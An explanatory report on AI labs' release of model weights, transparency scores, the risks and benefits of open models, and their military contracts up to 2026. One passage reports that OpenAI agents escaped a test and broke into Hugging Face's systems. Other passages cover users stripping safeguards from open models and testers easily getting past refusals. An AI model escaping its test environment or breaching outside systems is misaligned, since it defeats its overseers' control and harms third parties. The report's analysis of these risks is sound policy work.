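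DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that closed source gives a company only a temporary lead, that its real advantage is the knowledge its team builds up, and that publishing work helps attract talented people. Alibaba has become more selective about which model weights it releases. It released those of its Qwen 3 models in 2025 but withheld those of its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max.

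**Mistral** has also alternated between withholding and releasing model weights. Medium 3, its flagship in 2025, was available only through an API. Mistral previewed Large 4 the same way on 6 October 2026, promised to release the weights by the end of the month, and released them on 29 October. It promotes the model for defence against cyberattacks but concedes that it could also make attacks easier. Mistral reports that the model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests in the company's own tests.

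**Anthropic** has not released the weights of any Claude model. Like Google, it gives security as a reason for withholding some information, and its safety policy treats weight theft as a danger in itself. It also has a commercial interest in keeping control of its models. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on their models' outputs.

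Anthropic publishes more about how Claude should behave. In January 2026 it released a long document, which it calls a constitution, describing the values and priorities it wants Claude to have. It gave up copyright in the text so that anyone can reuse it. Anthropic said publishing the document would help people tell intended behaviour from unintended. The constitution covers Anthropic's mainstream models but not every specialised one. It describes Anthropic's aims, so it isn't evidence that Claude behaves as intended.

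**Ai2** releases the most. It has published the weights, training data, training code and evaluation code for its Olmo models, along with copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Ai2 says researchers can't properly study how a model learns without access to the whole process. With Olmo, they can check, for instance, whether a fact was in the training data before the model first got it right. But Ai2 is a non-profit, and Olmo is much weaker than the best commercial models, so complete openness costs it little revenue.

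It is hard to tell how much the companies' stated reasons matter, because safety and revenue often favour the same decision. A closed model is easier both to supervise and to charge for. Companies that trail the leaders have less to lose by giving weights away and may gain users and talent. In a ranking of 1 September 2026 that Mozilla reproduces, the four strongest models were closed and the next four were open. Meta's decision to release Muse Spark but not Muse Wonder, and Alibaba's decision to withhold Qwen4-Max, fit the commercial explanation, but they would also fit a sincere belief that the most capable models are the most dangerous to release.

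### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A company's release record shows how open it is, but not how transparent. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities started in 2023, is the most detailed attempt to measure transparency. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks.

Wan and colleagues published the latest edition in December 2025. They asked 100 yes-or-no questions about each company and its flagship model, and gave one point for each adequate disclosure. Of these questions, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, labour, computing power and energy; 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks, safeguards and release; and 36 concern what happens afterwards, such as who uses it and how the company handles misuse. Two researchers scored every answer separately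 and agreed 89.4% of the time. GCRI did not report a check like this for its own survey.

The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the index's highest ever, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for the lowest at 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data. Ten of the 13 gave none of the key information about the environmental impact of building their models.

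The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the apparent fall in 2025 is hard to interpret because the indicators changed. The researchers kept only 9 of the old indicators unchanged, made several of the other old ones stricter and wrote 55 new ones. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities in general terms, such as "text generation". It now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

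The number of companies that prepared reports for the researchers also fell, from 14 in 2024 to seven in 2025. The 2024 reports often included facts the companies had never published before. In 2025, the researchers had to search public sources for the other six companies. This probably lowered the average score too, since companies that prepared reports generally scored higher. Still, some of the decline was real. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

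The five companies with open-weight flagships averaged 50 points and the eight with closed flagships about 35. IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole gap. Among the eight AGI developers in the index, the averages are almost equal:

| Developer | Flagship in the 2025 index | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | 41 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | 35 |
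| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | 18 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | 14 |

The three open-weight developers average 29.7 and the five closed ones 30.8. Eight companies are too few to establish a general rule, but knowing that an AGI developer releases weights isn't enough to predict how much else it discloses. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, did not respond to the researchers. The researchers left out non-profits such as Ai2.

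The index has other limits. Every indicator counts equally, so releasing the weights earns one point, the same as publishing terms of use, which all 13 companies did. Companies also earn points for disclosure even if the facts they disclose are not reassuring. The scores describe models from 2025, so they do not cover Meta's later policy change or the release of Mistral Large 4.

### DeepSeek and Anthropic compared

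DeepSeek releases its weights but discloses relatively little else, while Anthropic does roughly the reverse. The table converts the percentages that Wan and colleagues give for selected topics into points.

| Topic | Points available | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Computing power and energy | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| How the company acquired its data | 12 | 2 | 3 |
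| Risks | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Safeguards in the model | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| How much and for what people use it | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Monitoring after release | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Rules for the model's behaviour | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Rules for users | 5 | 3 | 5 |

A university laboratory that wants to know whether R1 will help someone write malicious software can download the model and test it with and without safeguards, and DeepSeek can't stop the study. DeepSeek also disclosed its training hardware and how long the final training run took. But the laboratory can't learn from DeepSeek how people use R1 or what misuse the company has seen. DeepSeek can't monitor copies running on other people's machines, but it could report on use and misuse of its own service.

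With Claude 4, the laboratory depends much more on Anthropic. Anthropic was one of only four companies to test its model for risks before release and publish the results when it released the model. It was one of three to publish evidence on how well its safeguards worked. It has also published an analysis of a million conversations with Claude. But outsiders can't repeat its risk tests exactly, because Anthropic did not publish the code and prompts.

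Anthropic is also far from transparent overall. It earned 3 of the 34 points for what went into the model, and it did not make clear how a user's request to delete data affects its training data. Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, is a stronger example of disclosure without open weights. It scored 72 and published an estimate of what its model cost to build, about $7 million to $8 million. The most powerful models cost far more, and Wan and colleagues found that developers disclosed the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most.

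## Judging whether openness raises or lowers risk

When DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, a university laboratory and a criminal gang can both download them. Supporters and critics of openness accept this, but they disagree about how much the gang gains over what it could already do, and about whether the value of the laboratory's work outweighs that gain.

### Two early views

Nick Bostrom made the best-known early case for caution in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He considered openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately, because he expected them to have different effects. He thought more openness would mostly do good in the short term, but he worried about the period just before someone builds a very advanced AI.

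A laboratory that is a year ahead of its nearest rival can spend most of that year testing its system and still finish first. If it publishes its code and science as it goes, its lead may shrink to a month, and it would lose by pausing for longer than that. Openness about code and science could therefore make slow safety measures impractical for any laboratory that wants to win. Openness about safety techniques and goals doesn't have this drawback, so Bostrom thought it was probably good. His verdict on the rest depended partly on whose welfare counts. People alive today gain from getting useful AI sooner, whereas someone who gives future generations equal weight should accept a long delay to avoid a catastrophe.

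Bostrom's argument assumes that the leader would spend its lead on safety. Ben Goertzel, who favoured open-source AGI because he distrusted large corporations, had little reason to assume that. If a company would use its lead to dominate markets and influence governments, publishing the code protects everyone else from it. People who worried about AI risk were also divided on openness. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, thought people were justified in fearing a concentration of the power to create AGI and determine its values.

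Recent events support both Bostrom and Goertzel. Some leading developers have made their pledges to pause conditional on what competitors do, as Bostrom expected of laboratories in a close race. Those pledges were some of the best public evidence that a leading developer would use its lead for safety, so weakening them makes Goertzel's distrust look more reasonable.

### The case for releasing weights

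Twenty-five organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Mozilla, signed NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter of 24 July 2026 that asked American policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open-weight models. By August well over a hundred had signed, including OpenAI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*.

The signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, while many independent teams can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. They compare this with open-source software, which supports most of the internet. The comparison is imperfect because a programmer can read a faulty line of code and correct it, but nobody can tell what is wrong with a single weight by reading it. Outsiders can still test an open model in ways its developer never thought of.

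Research is probably the strongest part of the case for openness. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers need weights for several kinds of work on how models function and how to make them safer. Companies regularly retire closed models, so other scientists can't repeat experiments on them. Some studies, such as one that simulated how people behave online, including their abuse, also need a model without safety filters. With open weights, researchers don't have to ask the developer's permission, but some questions, such as where a model's biases come from, also require the training data.

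Supporters also want to spread power more widely. The developer of a closed model decides alone what counts as acceptable behaviour, and a flaw in a model used by thousands of products affects all of them at once. Open weights let other organisations make different choices. But Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open weights do much to reduce concentration among the companies that train models or make chips. By their estimate, the computing needed to train Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, and leading models now cost far more.

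Customers also become more independent of their suppliers. The bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models for download. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own servers and finished in hours what they said would usually take days. This is one company's account, and Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but it is a clear example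 of safeguards on closed models hindering a defender during an attack.

### The case against

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the control a developer loses by releasing a model's weights. The developer can no longer see misuse, ban users, improve its filters or withdraw the model, and users can remove the safeguards trained into it. AISI also recognises the benefits of releasing weights, and some of its own safety researchers depend on open-weight models.

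People often remove the safeguards from open-weight models. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel counted thousands of altered models on Hugging Face whose guardrails had been stripped out. Hundreds were versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss, which had been released only weeks or months earlier. Many who make these models may simply dislike refusals, but anyone with worse intentions can download the models too.

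Monitoring can help a developer catch and stop misuse. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic could find, ban and report these accounts partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. If the same people had run an open model on their own machines, its developer would not have seen what they were doing.

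Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, thinks critics of open release exaggerate what this control achieves. He argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026) that a company can revoke access only for its own customers, and that the dangerous people were never customers. The Claude case contradicts the second claim, since at least some worrying users did have accounts. His first claim holds up better, because Anthropic can't stop a banned user from switching to a downloaded model, and Hugging Face already hosts about two million models.

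Dario Amodei answered the open letter on 27 July in a statement that Anthropic published. He said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models as a category. He disputed the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and gave biology as his main example. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, whereas developing and distributing a defence takes years, even with an effort like the one that produced the COVID-19 vaccines. He wanted rigorous tests before release to settle such questions.

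Both sides have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observes that companies with closed models benefit when policymakers scrutinise open ones. On the other side, Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and cloud companies can rent out computers for models they did not pay to train. These interests are a reason to check each claim carefully, but they don't show which claims are false.

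### Working out marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing it and applied them to particular kinds of misuse. One was using AI to find vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can exploit. The table gives their analysis as of February 2024.

| Step | Kapoor and colleagues' answer for finding software flaws |
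|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states use a model to search software for flaws |
| 2. Estimate the existing risk | Attackers already have free automated tools; they need one flaw, while defenders must deal with all of them |
| 3. List the existing defences | Defenders run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer protections so that one flaw is not enough |
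| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of criminals succeeding with an open model; closed models are easier to monitor, but legitimate and malicious searches look alike |
| 5. Judge how easily society can defend itself | Models can improve defenders' own tools, and defenders have better access to their own systems |
| 6. State assumptions and uncertainty | Defenders keep access to the best tools and invest in them; better models do not greatly change the balance |

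Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. When they applied the same steps to fake sexual images of real people, they found considerable marginal risk. Users could adapt open image models to depict a particular person, amateurs could run them on a laptop, and the available defences were weak. A general verdict on open models would have hidden this difference. They also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out or only partly covered some of the steps. Those six studies could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk, though the missing steps did not make them wrong.

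The low rating for finding software flaws now needs revision. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 to study security fixes for the Firefox browser. Developers often publish a fix in the public code before users receive the update, and a skilled reader can work back from the fix to the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a result published on 29 October 2026, in which the model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Researchers ran this test, so step 4 still lacks a documented case of misuse, but it is now hard to argue that open models add little to what a fairly unskilled attacker can do.

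In step 6, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep access to the best tools. That assumption is also in doubt, because Hugging Face lost that access just when it needed it, but this counts in favour of openness. An updated analysis would have to count both the cheaper attacks and the defence that an open model made possible.

Even a complete analysis can't settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of. OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, a baseline that Özcan and colleagues criticise as a moving target. If every developer compares its model with the previous release, each increase in risk can look small while the total grows a great deal.

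### How far open models lag behind

Open models are generally weaker than the best closed ones, so attackers usually get each new ability later. Two organisations have measured the delay.

| Measurement | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | January to May 2026 | about 4 months |
| AISI, cyber tasks | open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
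| AISI, cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, tested by July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber tasks | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI measures general ability with an index that combines results from many benchmarks. To estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones, it takes the best open model on each day and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. This rule is lenient, because Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from resampled scores and counts the open model as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring the open model to have the higher score raises the lag from four months to six. The true gap may be larger still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't release all their best closed models.

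AISI tested specific skills with 70 short cyber tasks, allowing five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt cost about $85 with the Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

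Moonshot's Kimi K3 soon did better. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and AISI tested it together on the same network. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result shows more danger to small, poorly protected organisations than to a bank. On a separate set of 41 real browser flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest closed models did so on about 20 of them.

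A lag gives defenders time to use the best closed models before attackers have equivalent models without safeguards. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives vetted organisations early access to its cyber models so that they can find and fix flaws. Four months is plenty for a browser maker that can send an update to most users in days. It may be nearly useless to a hospital whose scanners get new software once a year, and it is far too short to develop a vaccine. Publishing a fix can also show attackers where to look, as the Firefox result illustrates, so finding flaws during the lag protects users only if they install the updates.

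Astral Codex Ten argues that the lag would also limit the danger of an open model trying to seize power, because the best closed systems would be about six months ahead of it. But this helps only if companies can make those closed systems reliably do what people intend, and the essay concedes that nobody yet knows how.

A short lag also strengthens Bostrom's argument. A company that delays a model by four months for safety tests may find that a rival is giving away a comparable one by the time it finishes. Open release contributes to this by giving every other developer a stronger model to build on, though closed competitors catch up as well.

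### Safeguards that might survive release

Developers usually train a model on vast amounts of text and then teach it to refuse dangerous requests. The dangerous knowledge stays in the weights, and further training can undo the refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead tests removing dangerous text before training so that the model never learns it.

The researchers trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models further on such material. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments) of this training, more than earlier studies had tried. They were the most resistant models in every comparison but one. Further training on harmless encyclopaedia articles weakened models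 protected only by methods applied after the main training, but it did not weaken the filtered models. Combining filtering with those later methods gave stronger protection than either alone.

The experiment shows that a safeguard can survive release for some time against someone trying to remove it. But the models were less than a hundredth the size of Meta's Muse Spark Open, and a government laboratory could train for much longer. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that a user supplies, for example through a search tool. Filtering probably suits biology better than cybersecurity, because a model needs much the same knowledge to repair software as to attack it.

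Tests of the leading open models in 2026 found much weaker protection. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's cyber tasks, but the testers easily got past the refusals. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in AISI's joint test with CAISI. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the best closed models in ability but far behind in safety.

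A developer can instead assume that its safeguards will fail. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained it to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions and measured how dangerous it became. This tests the model as a determined criminal could modify it, so it is a much better basis for a release decision than counting refusals. Özcan and colleagues note, however, that no outside body supervised the decision, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

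### ChatBIT and the limits of a licence

A developer that can't enforce its rules technically may still hope its licence will deter people. In June 2024, six Chinese researchers published a paper on ChatBIT, a chatbot they had adapted for military work from Llama 2 13B, a fairly small Meta model. Reuters reported that they came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body (*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Dawn, 2024). They wanted the tool to gather and process intelligence and provide reliable information for operations, according to the Taipei Times copy of the report (2024).

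The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* reports that Meta's terms explicitly forbade this use. The ban didn't prevent it, and Meta could not take the weights back. Meta could in theory have sued, but a lawsuit is unlikely to deter a foreign army.

If Meta had kept Llama closed, the researchers would have had to send military material to an American company's servers, and the company could have cut them off. It is much less clear how much Llama helped China's army. TechRadar's *Chinese researchers repurpose Meta's Llama model for military intelligence applications* reports that analysts found ChatBIT's claimed performance hard to confirm, because its makers gave no clear test methods or accessible data. Llama 2 was also nearly a year old, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba were already releasing the weights of their own models. Llama may therefore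 have added little risk, even though its licence did nothing to stop the military use.

### Findings that would change minds

The signatories of the July letter want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable for a product its maker can recall, but harder to defend for model weights, because copies of the weights will still exist after the harm. But a test shows only what a model can do, so a government that relied on tests alone might block releases that nobody would have misused.

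Supporters of open release should become more cautious if a controlled trial found that untrained people using an open model with its safeguards removed got much further on a safe substitute for dangerous laboratory work than people using web search and ordinary closed models. Kapoor and colleagues cite two early studies in which language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack, but the models tested were far weaker than today's. Supporters should also become more cautious if investigators traced a serious attack to an open model, especially if a closed provider's monitoring would have caught it.

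Opponents of openness should worry less if filtering training data worked as well on the largest models as it did in *Deep Ignorance*, and if it still worked when users supplied the missing information. Their view could also change if records from Anthropic or OpenAI showed that most people they ban already use open models for the same purpose, because monitoring would then prevent less harm than it seems to.

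For cyberattacks, the most useful evidence may be how long organisations take to install security updates. If most hospitals, utilities and small businesses do so within about four months, they can protect themselves before open models catch up with closed ones. If they usually take a year, attackers with open models will have several months to exploit flaws that defenders already know how to fix.

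## Establishing an organisation's military ties

All six American and European developers that the Future of Life Institute reviews would now count as having military connections under GCRI's yes-or-no rule. Comparing how close each developer's work comes to the use of force is more informative.

### Six grades of military tie

The table starts with the ties furthest from the use of force.

| Type of tie | Example | Usual public evidence | What secrecy hides |
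|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | The US Office of Naval Research funded Leabra | Grant notices, acknowledgements in papers | Classified research, and funding that companies never mention |
| Office and logistics use | Pentagon staff use Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT through a general portal | Official announcements, company statements | What staff ask the models to do |
| Cyber defence | OpenAI helps DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, secure open-source software | Company statements, contract notices | Whether a unit also uses the tools to attack |
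| Intelligence analysis on classified networks | US agencies used Claude through the software company Palantir | Security accreditations, company statements, contracts | Most contract terms, and the questions analysts ask |
| Support for targeting | US forces reportedly used Claude to identify targets in Iran | Press reports, court records, official investigations | Nearly everything |
| Weapons development | Mistral is developing models with the drone maker Helsing | Partnership announcements, prototype contracts | What the model does inside the weapon, and how often it fails |

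Most of these examples come from the institute's evidence on military use. The institute warns that its entries vary in strength. Company announcements and official contracts are direct evidence, while some press claims are unverified and the companies dispute them.

A general-purpose model can fit several grades at once. An army with a chatbot on a classified network could use it both to summarise reports and to rank targets. Establishing what the army actually does with it requires records of use, which armies usually keep secret, because the contract shows only the most the army may do. Sometimes even the developer doesn't know. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei could not say whether US forces had used Anthropic's tools in a strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren.

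A developer may sign a military agreement months before anyone uses its model. In December 2025, xAI announced that the Pentagon had chosen Grok for GenAI.mil, a portal for about three million military and civilian staff, with a planned start in early 2026. Grok didn't join the portal until 31 August 2026, together with ChatGPT, according to Vincent (2026), *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

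Armies can use open-weight models without the developer's agreement, as the Chinese researchers behind ChatBIT did with Llama. It is therefore worth recording whether a developer supplied a model to an army or the army downloaded it.

### How usage policies changed

Usage policies, the rules on what customers may do with a developer's models, are the easiest evidence to find. Four leading developers loosened their policies or made exceptions to them between January 2024 and February 2025.

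OpenAI was the first to change its policy. Until 10 January 2024, the policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare", as The Intercept (2024) reported. The new version banned users from harming themselves or others and kept weapons development as an example, but left out "military and warfare". OpenAI said it wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. The Decoder reported that a spokesperson would not say whether the ban on harming others generally excluded military use. According to Army Technology, OpenAI also said it made the change because it was already working with DARPA on cybersecurity and the old wording left it unclear whether such work was allowed.

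Meta's policy for Llama normally bars "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", but Meta has made an exception for some governments and contractors. On 4 November 2024, it opened the models to US government agencies, defence contractors and four close US allies: Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In September 2025, it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, and NATO and EU institutions. Someone who read only the general policy would wrongly conclude that Meta refuses military work.

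Anthropic's change is harder to date. In November 2024 it announced that Palantir and Amazon's cloud division would bring Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies. But in July 2025 Anthropic said its first federal deployments, in national security, had begun more than a year earlier, which was before the Palantir announcement. In June 2025 it released Claude Gov for national security customers, a set of models that "refuse less" when they work with classified material. Anthropic lists exceptions to its usage policy for government customers on a separate page. It says it has never agreed to the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

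On 4 February 2025, Google deleted a section of its AI Principles called "applications we will not pursue", which since 2018 had ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika cited a "complex geopolitical landscape" and argued that democracies should lead in AI for national security. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to stricter terms, which barred the use of DeepMind's technology for any military or surveillance work.

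At least three of these companies had defence or national security customers before the change in their usage policies became public. OpenAI's customers included DARPA, and Anthropic had early federal deployments. Google and Amazon jointly signed a $1.2 billion contract in 2021 to provide cloud services to the Israeli government and military, and in 2022 Google won a place on the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud programme. Google's old principles did not ban all military work, so these contracts may not have broken them. But a researcher who uses policy changes to date military ties will often date them too late. The method is even less useful for xAI and Mistral, because the Future of Life Institute records no earlier ban at either company.

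### The Pentagon awards of July 2025

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies had to compete for individual orders, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) adds that the total would reach $800 million only if the office used every option in all four contracts, which was not guaranteed.

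At signing, the Pentagon obligated (legally committed) only $1,999,998 to OpenAI, 1% of the ceiling, according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts. HigherGov's entry for Anthropic and the records for the other two awards give the same figure, so the firm commitment to all four companies was about $8 million. By 31 March 2026, more than nine months after OpenAI's award, the recorded value of its agreement had grown by one dollar. OpenAI had by then agreed to put its models on classified networks, so the public record either lags or leaves out the classified work.

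Another contract committed more money but attracted much less attention. In October 2025, US Cyber Command agreed to pay OpenAI $3.5 million for a year of "AI platform training", according to HigherGov. That description is too vague to show whether the training was for office work, cyber defence or cyberattacks.

A company can also appear in contract records under another name. The fourth award went to AIQ Phase LLC, according to EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025). The award's contract number comes directly after Anthropic's, and its date and terms match those of the award xAI announced, so AIQ Phase is almost certainly xAI's contracting company. Anyone who searched the records for "xAI" would miss it. It is also possible to count an award twice. The Future of Life Institute lists a $200 million contract for OpenAI in June 2025 and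 another in July, but these are the same award. OpenAI received it a month before the other three companies received theirs.

### What the companies agreed to do

In its announcement, OpenAI (2025) emphasised office work, saying its government programme would help public servants "cut down on the red tape and paperwork". The uses it named for the Pentagon contract included analysing purchasing data and proactive cyber defence, according to GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*. In its own notice, the Pentagon also mentioned warfighting.

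The Intercept later sued for the contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. All four companies agreed in the contracts to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They also agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, brief it on how their models perform and join exercises that simulate real events. In return, the Pentagon could brief them on its operations and future plans.

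Under the contracts, the companies also forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, calls this a conflict of interest. She says the companies' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and favoured risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race. The Pentagon has good reason to ask developers, because they know things about their unreleased models that nobody else knows. But Khlaaf's objection is a strong argument for getting independent assessments as well.

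A 27 February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract lets the company place engineers within the military to help staff use its system, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or field. This is a closer tie than selling software, and neither a usage policy nor a contract's value would have revealed it. The amendment also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The documents for Google and xAI have no such section. This doesn't show that those companies have weaker oversight, because the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks.

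*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a version of OpenAI's contract included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the final contract does not include it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one, then told The Intercept to disregard that answer while the Pentagon looked into the matter.

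OpenAI's own account confirms that the Pentagon asked for the clause, but the evidence doesn't show that OpenAI agreed to it. The Intercept has disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. A model that refuses fewer requests can still have limits, as Anthropic's Claude Gov shows. It matters most which requests the model stops refusing, but the redactions hide this.

### Classified networks in 2026

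According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), the Pentagon and other agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations until the end of February 2026. Business Today reports in *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* that the Pentagon then excluded Anthropic for refusing to drop its two limits, and that an appeals court upheld the exclusion on 25 September. Officials expected to move all classified work to other suppliers by October, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

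xAI and OpenAI reached agreements for classified networks in February. On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It said they could be used for "lawful operational use". This is close to an all-lawful-purposes clause, a contract term that lets a government customer use a model for anything the law allows.

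The Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained in July that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing else about the contracts. She asked whether all eight companies had agreed to the same terms, what safeguards the contracts contained, and whether the Pentagon used AI to select targets. She also asked why it had chosen Reflection, a start-up that had not publicly released a model. Warren is a critic of the administration, but her questions are a useful list of what outsiders did not know.

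Of the AGI developers with these agreements, OpenAI has said the most about the limits in its own. Chief executive Sam Altman said the agreement reflected a ban on domestic mass surveillance and "human responsibility for the use of force", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). He told staff the government would let OpenAI build its own "safety stack", a layered system of safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also said it would provide its models only through the cloud, which should make it harder to use them in a drone that has to work without a connection.

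Critics found loopholes in the surveillance terms, and OpenAI soon added a ban on intentionally using its system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance based on personal data bought from companies. The ban covers only intentional surveillance, so an agency could still collect Americans' data incidentally while watching someone else.

The limit on weapons is less clear. As OpenAI described it in March, the contract barred its technology from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. But Warren notes that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons, and its main directive on them calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon can rewrite that directive, so the contract may add little to the Pentagon's own restrictions. In July, OpenAI stated the limit without the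 qualification, as "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Pentagon and OpenAI may have changed the contract by then, or OpenAI may have been summarising it loosely.

Google said it remained committed to a consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". It did not publicly ask the Pentagon for firm guarantees. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI emphasised what its models could do for soldiers rather than any limits.

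### Weapons partnerships and Mistral's work in Europe

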